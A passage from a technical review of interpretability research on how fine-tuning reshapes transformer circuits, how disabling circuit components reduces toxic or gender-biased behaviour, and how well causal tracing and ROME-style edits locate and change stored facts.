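Fine-tuning can also leave a mechanism intact and hide it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked partly with Tracr, a tool that builds a transformer to carry out a given program, so that its abilities are known exactly. One of their models counted how often the letter a, say, occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count b instead, on data in which there were always q more b's than a's. The model could then get every training example right by computing

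new output = g(f(x))

where f is the old ability to count a's and g adds q. If q is 3, a string with four a's and seven b's gets the right answer, 7. A string with four a's and five b's also gets 7, which is wrong.

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. They often found it in a few weights or neurons in the second half of the model, and when they removed it, the old ability returned. The ability also returned after a few steps of further fine-tuning on the original kind of data. They found similar behaviour in models trained on artificial grammars and on simple children's stories.

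Training that seems to remove a dangerous ability may therefore only hide it, and later training on something unrelated could bring it back. The counting experiment shows that wrappers can form, but because the researchers deliberately put a shortcut into the data, it doesn't show how often they form in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Arithmetic that the model can't yet do

Wang, Hu and colleagues object that this line of work mostly studies tasks the model could already do. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially did poorly on. LoRA raised accuracy on addition and subtraction from 47% to 97% with numbers up to 100, and from 10% to 70% with numbers up to 500. Accuracy on number sequences rose from 16% to 93%.

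The circuits before and after fine-tuning had similar nodes, but their edges changed two to three times as much. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, and most of the new nodes were in the middle and later layers. The early layers changed little. The same pattern appeared with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few parameters, and in two larger models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning creates a new circuit, mainly by reconnecting components that were already involved. Their method, CircuitLoRA, uses the location of the changed edges to decide where LoRA should train more parameters.

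Edges tend to change at a higher rate than nodes anyway, so the trend over fine-tuning is more informative than the ratio of the two rates. Fewer nodes and edges changed between checkpoints as fine-tuning went on and accuracy levelled off. Random variation in the search should affect late checkpoints as well as early ones, so the last few comparisons give a rough upper limit on the noise, and the additional early changes are probably real. However, the search may be noisier while the model performs badly, which would exaggerate the early changes.

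### Does starting competence explain the disagreement?

A plausible explanation is how well the model could already do the task before further training. A model that already has a working circuit can improve by strengthening it, whereas a model without one has to build it from the available parts. The IOI experiment supports this explanation, because the researchers also trained on the task itself and the mechanism stayed the same.

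But the studies also measure different things. Prakash and colleagues counted attention heads and tested whether the old circuit still worked. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared lists of edges and did not run the old circuit in the new model. Both studies found considerable continuity in the nodes, the only thing they both examined.

The entity-tracking result would also look like a large change by the other study's measure. If the 175 heads in Goat-7B include all 72 original heads, the Jaccard similarity between the two circuits is 72/175, or 0.41, and the 103 added heads equal 143% of the original circuit. Prakash and colleagues still describe this as enhancing an existing mechanism, because the new heads perform the same functions as the old ones.

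The training data differ as well. Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic and got better at tracking the contents of boxes as a side effect. Training on one task may change the circuit for another task less than training on that other task directly would.

Two tests would help settle the question. The first is to run the circuit that Pythia uses for arithmetic before fine-tuning in the fine-tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did with Llama-7B. If the circuit recovers most of the new accuracy, the changes in the edge list matter little. The second is to compare addition and subtraction over different number ranges, where the same model's starting accuracy varied from 10% to 47%. If initial competence explains how much the edges change, they should change more where the model started out worse. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured changes for these ranges but did not relate them to starting accuracy.

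Until someone runs such tests, competence is best treated as a partial explanation. The researchers counted different things, and that alone could explain much of the disagreement.

### A faithful circuit in a model that fails

The comparison also assumes that the circuits before and after fine-tuning are for the same behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues calculate faithfulness as

faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%

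where F(M) is the performance of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit. If F were accuracy, a high score could mean very little. Suppose the model gets 10 of 100 sums right and the circuit gets 8 right, but not the same ones. Faithfulness would be 80%, although the two never agree on a correct answer.

The researchers say they use KL divergence, which largely avoids this problem, but a circuit that faithfully reproduces wrong answers doesn't necessarily do any addition. For 212 + 149, for example, the model might reliably give a three-digit number of about the right size before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the circuit has to produce 361. If most of the edges differ between the two circuits, the model may have switched from estimating to adding, in which case fine-tuning did not rewire an existing addition circuit.

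Circuits for different arithmetic tasks also share many edges. In the same study, the 100 highest-scoring edges for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 included 69 of the top 100 from the combined circuits for the two separate steps. But the circuits for addition or subtraction already shared 51 of their top 100 edges with the circuits for multiplication or division.

A fairer comparison would use only problems that the model gets right both before and after fine-tuning. For sums up to 100, the researchers set aside 1,000 problems for testing. At 47% accuracy, about 470 would remain. Some would be lucky guesses, but if the edges changed just as much on these problems, that would be much stronger evidence that fine-tuning had replaced a working circuit.

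### Teaching a model new facts

Continued pretraining means training a finished model on more text, usually to add or update knowledge. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three models for ten epochs on updated versions of about 9,200 Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places. They tested the models after each epoch.

In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the loss fell throughout training. Recall of facts from the pages rose from 30% to 40% by the fourth epoch of LoRA training and then stalled, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 50% to 26% by the end. All three models generally improved little on entities that were rare in the pretraining data. Mousavi and colleagues cite a related finding from an earlier circuit study, *How do LLMs acquire new knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues,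 2025), that models learn frequent information more readily than rare or new content.

Using an earlier study's method, researchers ran EAP-IG at every epoch to find the 50,000 highest-scoring edges for recalling heads of state. After the first epoch, most of the original circuit's edges were no longer in this set, and the overlap continued to shrink. They conclude that training keeps overwriting the pathways for factual recall, which would explain why the model gains facts and then loses them.

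One of their own results fits poorly with this. When they ran fixed circuits in the model at different epochs and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten predictions, the circuit from before training did best in the last epochs. The old edges could therefore still support recall, even though most no longer ranked among the highest-scoring. This resembles the entity-tracking result, where an old circuit kept working inside a changed model. The circuits are also large, at roughly 13% of all edges if we count edges as in GPT-2 small, so many of the edges that dropped out may have been marginal.

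The evidence is thin. All the prompts used one template, "The name of the current head of state of … is", filled in with 16 countries. The researchers downloaded the training pages in January 2025, but the answers they counted as correct for Poland and Ireland are presidents who took office later. The five repeated runs gave almost identical results, but they don't appear to have used different prompts, so they are of little use for estimating sampling noise.

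A useful control would be to train the model for one epoch only on pages it had already seen. If the overlap fell just as far, the cause would be further training in general rather than the new knowledge.

### Changing how the model generates text

The most drastic form of further training replaces the training objective. A standard language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token at a time using only the preceding text. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can turn an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model by training it further to fill in blanks.

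Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such conversions, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and from Llama 2 7B to DiffuLLaMA. They used four tasks. A model can solve two of them, IOI and giving a later year, from the preceding text alone. Later text or constraints on the whole answer matter in the other two, which were Countdown (finding a calculation that reaches a target number) and filling in a missing phrase.

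Unlike Wang, Hu and colleagues, they used only problems that both models in a pair solved, 500 for each task. They took the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model and compared how many the two shared. They also calculated the average depth of the circuit,

average layer = Σ (l · A(l)) / Σ A(l)

where A(l) is the total score of the components in layer l.

| Task | Edge similarity, Qwen to Dream | Edge similarity, Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA | Shift in average layer, Qwen to Dream | Shift in average layer, Llama 2 to DiffuLLaMA |
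|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 0.088 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | −4.3 | −5.6 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 | −11.7 | −11.8 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | 0.018 | −9.9 | −9.2 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.193 means that the two models share about 324 of their 1,000 edges, while 0.008 means they share about 16. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits where the preceding text is enough and reorganises them towards earlier layers where it isn't. The shifts in depth fit this conclusion better than the edge overlap does; Dream, for instance, kept slightly more of Qwen's edges on missing phrases than on IOI.

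The numbers also depend on the set-up. With a different kind of corrupted prompt, edge similarity on IOI rose from 0.193 to 0.390. On the missing-phrase task, the shift was about ten layers when Dream filled in the blanks in three steps, as in the main analysis. With two or four steps, it was only about three layers, less than on the task with years. Countdown is therefore the only task with clear evidence of a large move towards earlier layers.

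Ablations provide some support. Removing the edges that Qwen and Dream shared on IOI cut accuracy to 28%, compared with 92% after removing an equal number of randomly chosen edges that they did not share. The shared edges therefore matter, but they may have had higher scores, so a better control would match the edges' scores as well as their number. On Countdown, disabling the top-ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model reduced accuracy from 91% to 35%, while disabling as many random or later components left it at 89%. The paper does not explain why accuracy started at 91% when the two diffusion models solved only 48% and 32% of the full set of Countdown problems.

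Both models in each pair solved every problem in the comparison, yet most of the highest-scoring edges differed. So the ability to do a task before further training is not enough to keep a circuit's edges in place, at least when the objective changes. The conversion also changes the data and the way the model reads the text, and Kong and colleagues don't claim to separate these effects. Separating them would require a third model, trained further on the same data with the old objective.

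The same control matters for preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers people prefer, and for reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. The experiments above all trained models to predict tokens in existing text, so their results may not carry over to these methods. A researcher could run the old circuit in the newly trained model and compare it with random heads, as Prakash and colleagues did. But to attribute a change to the reward, they would also need to compare the model with one given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts.

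## Can an unwanted behaviour be removed by disabling part of its circuit?

Disabling part of a circuit can remove an unwanted behaviour, but the results vary widely. In one experiment it almost entirely stopped a classifier from relying on gender, while in another it only partly reduced toxic text from GPT-2. Few of these studies compare the edit with an edit of the same size at a random location, so it is often unclear how much the circuit search contributed. Self-repair can also undo part of an edit's effect. Researchers also use similar edits to erase facts and to suppress components that cause reasoning errors.

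### What the edit consists of

The simplest edit is to ablate chosen heads, features or edges and leave the rest of the model running, as in a test of necessity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists further choices that define an ablation, including how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to substitute, and at which token positions. Two researchers who disable the same circuit can therefore make quite different edits.

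Whenever we disable part of a circuit to remove a behaviour, we need to measure both how much of the behaviour remains and how much the edit damages the model's other abilities. The second measurement is necessary because ablating every head would remove any behaviour but also ruin the model.

An ablation at run time doesn't change the weights, so the software has to repeat it whenever the model runs, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. A change to the weights stays in every later copy. Some ablations are easy to make permanent this way, such as removing a head's output by setting its output weights to zero. An ablated edge is harder to make permanent, because no particular weight controls what one component passes to another through the residual stream.

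### Cutting edges to reduce toxic text

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, used run-time ablation to make GPT-2 small produce less toxic text. They drew the model as a graph with 11,611 edges, fewer than the 32,491 of Hanna and colleagues because each head had a single input. They then learned a switch for every edge by minimising

L(ordinary text) − α · L(toxic text) + λ · (penalty for ablating edges)

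where L is the model's loss. The objective favours ablations that make toxic text harder for the model to predict without affecting ordinary text. The ordinary text came from a collection of web pages, and the toxic text from posts on the forum 4chan that an automatic classifier had rated above 0.9 for toxicity. The penalty grew during training, so the search first found ablations that worked and then reduced their number.

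This approach looks for what Li and colleagues describe as a cut across the circuit, rather than the whole circuit. If all the information a behaviour needs has to pass through a few edges, removing those edges is enough to remove the behaviour.

The search chose 12 edges, about 0.1% of the total, when ablation meant setting the activation to zero, and 84 when it meant using the average activation. The researchers compared both kinds of ablation with two methods that change the weights. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the first two terms of the objective. The other was task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce toxic text and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

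| Model | Toxicity of output | Toxicity on worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges ablated | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges ablated | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
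| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The toxicity scores run from 0 to 1 and rate the model's continuations of toxic prompts. The worst prompts are those where the original model's output scored above 0.9.

Both ablated models wrote less toxic text and did about as well as the original on ordinary text. But their loss on existing toxic text barely changed. With 12 edges ablated, it rose by only 0.073, so the correct next token became about 7% less probable. With 84 edges ablated, it fell slightly. The paper defines removing a behaviour as raising the loss on examples of it, so neither edit succeeded by that definition.

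Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic output, but it also damaged the model in a way that can't be seen from the loss on ordinary text alone. When ordinary text followed toxic text, the fine-tuned model gave the correct token about one-sixteenth of the probability that the original model did. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore come from incoherent output. The ablations avoided this damage, which is their clearest advantage over fine-tuning.

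In a second experiment, on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the method came closer to full removal. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 connections reduced accuracy on the digit 3 to 21%, about chance level in that set-up. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

Neither experiment included a random control. Cutting 12 random edges would probably change little, so a more demanding control would be to run the same optimisation on a random subset of the edges. If the optimisation found equally good cuts there, the location of the original 12 would matter less than the optimisation itself.

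### Tuning only the heads linked to gender bias

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) did include a random control in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*. They also changed the weights, partly because run-time edits must be applied at every step of generation.

GPT-2 small tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". To find the attention heads responsible, researchers replaced activations with those from sentences such as "The man said that". They used three search methods: patching heads one at a time, ACDC, and a form of mask learning. Five heads ranked in the top ten under all three methods, and most of the heads found were in the last four layers.

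They then fine-tuned only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. For comparison, they fine-tuned larger parts of the model and, separately, ten random heads that none of the searches had found. They measured bias as the share of cases where the model preferred the more stereotyped wording. CrowS-Pairs covers gender stereotypes in general, WinoBias uses sentences that link pronouns to occupations, and Professions is the dataset used in the search. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures general damage to the model. The table gives percentage changes from the original model, and positive numbers mean less bias.

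| Part tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 44.2 |
| All attention layers | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 17.0 |
| Ten heads found by patching | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 16.6 |
| Ten heads found by mask learning | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 17.5 |

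On CrowS-Pairs, tuning the heads found by mask learning reduced the preference for stereotyped sentences from 58% to 55%, where 50% would mean no preference. Tuning random heads had no such effect. On WinoBias, however, tuning the located heads worked no better than tuning random ones, and tuning the whole model or the last four attention layers worked best. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different kinds of bias, which may depend on different components.

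Tuning the located heads also raised perplexity about as much as tuning random heads, so it did no less general damage. Tuning fewer weights did far less harm than tuning the whole model, but that didn't require searching for particular heads. The number of heads doesn't fully explain the damage either, because tuning all 48 heads in the last four layers did less harm than tuning any of the sets of ten.

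### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In both of these experiments, an optimiser or a score chose what to edit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead had a person decide, after a circuit search had produced a list of features short enough to read. Their method, SHIFT, is for classifiers that have learned to rely on an irrelevant cue. They tested it in an extreme case, where the cue predicts the label perfectly:

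1. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender worked as well as profession.
2. They searched for the sparse autoencoder features that the classifier relied on. For each feature, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature were zero. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
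3. They examined each feature by reading the text that activated it most and checking which tokens' probabilities it affected most. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote words associated with women.
4. They set those 55 features to zero.
5. They tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

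An optional further step is to retrain the classifier on the original biased data with the 55 features still disabled. The method uses no labelled examples that separate gender from profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
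| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer follows gender. Before the edit, the classifier mostly sorted people by gender. After the edit and retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

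Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them with the help of balanced labels. Marks and colleagues gave up on judging neurons because they could interpret almost none of them, and even neurons chosen with the labels gave much worse results than features did.

The circuit search made the person's task manageable, since each autoencoder has 32,768 features. The paper includes no comparison with disabling 55 random features from the same circuit. Disabling random features would probably also remove much of the information about profession, but the comparison would show how much the person's judgements added.

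### Later tests of SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model and turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

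In the original experiment, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 86%. Karvonen and colleagues found that the method also worked in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, and on product reviews. A single autoencoder was enough when they used newer types, whereas the original experiment used autoencoders throughout the model. *SAEBench* (2025) later included an automated version among its standard measures.

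SHIFT may need only a list of important features, not a circuit. In the tests that used a single autoencoder, the researchers ranked features by their direct effect on the classifier and didn't trace how earlier features produced later ones.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) run a more demanding test on two Gemma models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their SHIFT results for Pythia are identical to the original ones, so only the Gemma results are new evidence. The table gives accuracy on profession. Sparse probing, in the fourth row, uses a small number of autoencoder features without searching for a circuit.

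| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Sparse probing | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

Without retraining, SHIFT achieved only 13% of the possible improvement in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on gender fell to 52–53%, so the edit removed the unwanted cue. But the classifiers had probably learned little about profession, because gender was enough to get the training examples right. In these models, ablation helped mainly because retraining with the gender features disabled forced the classifiers to use other information.

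The advantage over sparse probing also shrank, from 9 percentage points in Pythia to 1 point in the largest Gemma model. Yin and colleagues' own method uses sparse regression to select features from a single layer, and it did slightly better than SHIFT. In Gemma-2-2B, its search took 47 seconds, compared with 371 for SHIFT. They attribute their small gain in accuracy to the autoencoder features, not to circuit learning.

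### When a backup takes over

An edit can fail even when the search has found the right component. Suppose head A writes the correct name into the output, and head B does the same only when A is silent:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| A | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3.0 |

Tested one at a time, both heads look unimportant, and their separate effects add up to only 0.2. Removing both destroys the behaviour.

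The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small behaves similarly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing its three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. When they also removed the eight known backup heads, the combined effect was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

Their method looks for backups by measuring each head's importance twice:

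growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

In the example, head B scores 2.8 − 0 = 2.8. Gong and colleagues apply the same principle but measure the effect on the model's whole output distribution instead of one logit difference. Given the three name movers, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model.

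To test whether the choice of main heads mattered, the researchers started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The success rate fell to 40%, so the method had found backups for the name movers in particular. The method is limited because someone must already know which heads to remove first.

*Slaying the Hydra* avoids this requirement by testing sets of heads together. Its algorithm, JuntaLearner, repeatedly draws a set of heads, patches them and measures the drop in performance. It then raises the chance of drawing heads from the sets that caused the largest drops. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and usually shrink to help separate the effects of individual heads.

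The method can also hold some later heads at their normal values so that they can't compensate. In the example, if B stays at its normal output of zero, removing A lowers the logit difference by the full 3.0. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, patching the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. When other heads could not compensate, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

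The paper evaluates circuits with two measures that suit removal better than faithfulness does:

kill = performance lost when the circuit is patched / performance lost when all heads are patched

net = kill (at most 1) − average kill on the model's other tasks (negative values count as 0)

If patching a circuit removes 90% of performance on its own task and an average of 15% on the others, its net score is 0.75. The researchers tested five tasks in each of three models, with up to 8 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over circuits of up to about 25 heads, with more weight given to smaller circuits.

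| Method of ranking heads | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Random rankings did far worse, so localisation clearly helps to disable these tasks. But with one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beat patching heads one at a time. The scores in the first row are probably too favourable, because the researchers used those same scores to choose the settings. The clearer gain is speed in the largest model, where training took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. The tasks were ordinary abilities such as IOI and addition, so the method still needs to be tested on an unwanted behaviour such as toxic text.

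Holding all eligible later heads fixed during the search, to prevent compensation, did not generally help. It lowered both kill and net in GPT-2 and Llama, while in Qwen3 it raised net but lowered kill. A likely reason is that backup heads can still compensate once the edit is in place. A search that holds them fixed can identify the heads that normally produce the behaviour, but removing those heads may not be the best way to stop it.

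## Does locating a fact in a model help to change or erase it?

Locating a fact has so far helped little in changing a model's answer to a particular question, because edits at many other places in the model work about as well. It seems to help more when the model must also give the new answer in other question formats, although most of that evidence comes from one study. Facts are a good test case because an edit is easy to check. If we edit a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, its answer should be "Paris" however we word the question, and its answers about other landmarks should stay the same.

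### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts. It is a form of denoising activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researchers add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually stops answering "Seattle". They then repeat the corrupted run, restoring the clean activation at one chosen token and layer.

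The effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

where P is the probability of the answer. If noise lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0 and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.46, that activation recovers half of what was lost. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the location less precise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject (such as "Needle" in "Space Needle") recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as we would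 expect so close to the prediction.

In a further test, the researchers held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring earlier activations. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped recover the correct answer, so their effect must pass through later MLP blocks. The researchers therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

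### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal with an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. ROME treats the second matrix as a memory. The vector that enters it is a key, and the vector that comes out is the value stored under that key. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads. The edit is

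W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the block's second matrix before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix afterwards.
- k is the subject's key, measured at its last token and averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject.
- v is the new value. Gradient descent looks for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its continuation of "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
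- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which directions ordinary keys use most, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is the change needed in the block's output, v − Wk, divided by a number that makes the edit exactly the right size.
- The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the block now outputs the new value for this subject.

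In a two-dimensional example, let C be the identity matrix, so that C⁻¹k is just k. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), with k = (1, 1) and v = (4, 0):

1. The old output is Wk = (2, 1).
2. The change needed is v − Wk = (2, −1).
3. The denominator is kᵀk = 1 + 1 = 2, so Λ = (1, −0.5).
4. The added matrix Λkᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5).
5. The new matrix W′ has the rows (3, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), and W′k = (4, 0), as required.

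The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that both its rows are multiples of the same vector, (1, 1). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this regularity can help identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

The edit also affects other subjects to the extent that their keys resemble k. The key (1, −1) is at right angles to k, so its output stays at (2, −1). The key (1, 0) is partly aligned with k, so its output moves from (2, 0) to (3, −0.5), half of the full change. The matrix C is meant to limit this damage. Suppose ordinary keys use the first direction much more than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and the output for (1, 0) moves by only a fifth of the full change. The output for k still becomes exactly v.

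MEMIT, a later method from the same group, extends this approach to thousands of facts. When it edits a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers.

On a set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited statement is weak evidence that tracing had found a layer with a special role in storing the fact. Meng and colleagues suspected that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. People who edit models often skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, for example, applied ROME at a software library's default layer.

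### Tracing results and edit success

If a fact's location matters, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers in turn. Their main measure of success was

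rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9, the range ROME and MEMIT usually edit, still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

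The researchers then asked how well they could predict the rewrite score from the edited layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both:

| Used for the prediction | Share of variance in ROME's rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in ROME's scores. But this comparison left little for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from failures at that layer.

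In more informative experiments, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and on four further problems: erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gives to a noisy prompt, and forcing the right answer to a noisy prompt. Across all combinations of method and problem, the edited layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it explained at most a further 3.2%. The link was strongest when fine-tuning forced the right answer to a noisy prompt, a problem that closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use. Tracing was no real help for erasing a fact, where the fact's location seems most relevant.

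The result held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and for other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. It also held for facts that causal tracing located in just a few layers. This is good evidence that causal tracing doesn't help us choose which layer to edit for a given fact, at least for short English statements in models of this size.

But tracing has been useful in other ways. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues point out that nobody had checked this for individual facts either.

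### Storing, retrieving and overriding

A model can store a fact in one place and retrieve it through others, but an edit somewhere else can still change its answer, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose three MLP blocks put "Seattle" ahead of "Paris" by 1, 4 and 1 logits, for a total lead of 6. Tracing will point to the second block. But an edit that adds 10 logits for "Paris" puts "Paris" ahead by 4, whichever block we edit.

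Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, in which many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. But they note that later layers depend on the right kind of input from earlier ones, and that arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a transformer, so it should matter where new information enters. They leave open why it seems to matter so little.

In the example, the three blocks still contribute their 6 logits for "Seattle" after an edit that only adds to the third block's output. The information is still in the model, and another question format might bring it out. An edit can therefore suppress an answer on the original prompt without erasing the fact. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the fact was stored at the edited location.

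### Editing the components that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, offer the strongest reply to the case against localisation. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that this is because it identifies the wrong components. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to favour those that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. If the question takes a different form, the same fact can reach the output by another route. They therefore argue that an edit should change the earlier step, called fact lookup, in which MLP blocks add information about the subject to the residual stream.

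The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with two datasets. One lists 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays basketball, baseball or American football. The other is CounterFact, a broader collection of facts created to test ROME.

For the athletes, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a person's sport from the model's activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers chose the MLP blocks in those layers. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so the researchers used path patching to find the components with the largest direct effect on the answer. They then looked for MLP blocks that affected the answer through those components, and edited only these earlier blocks.

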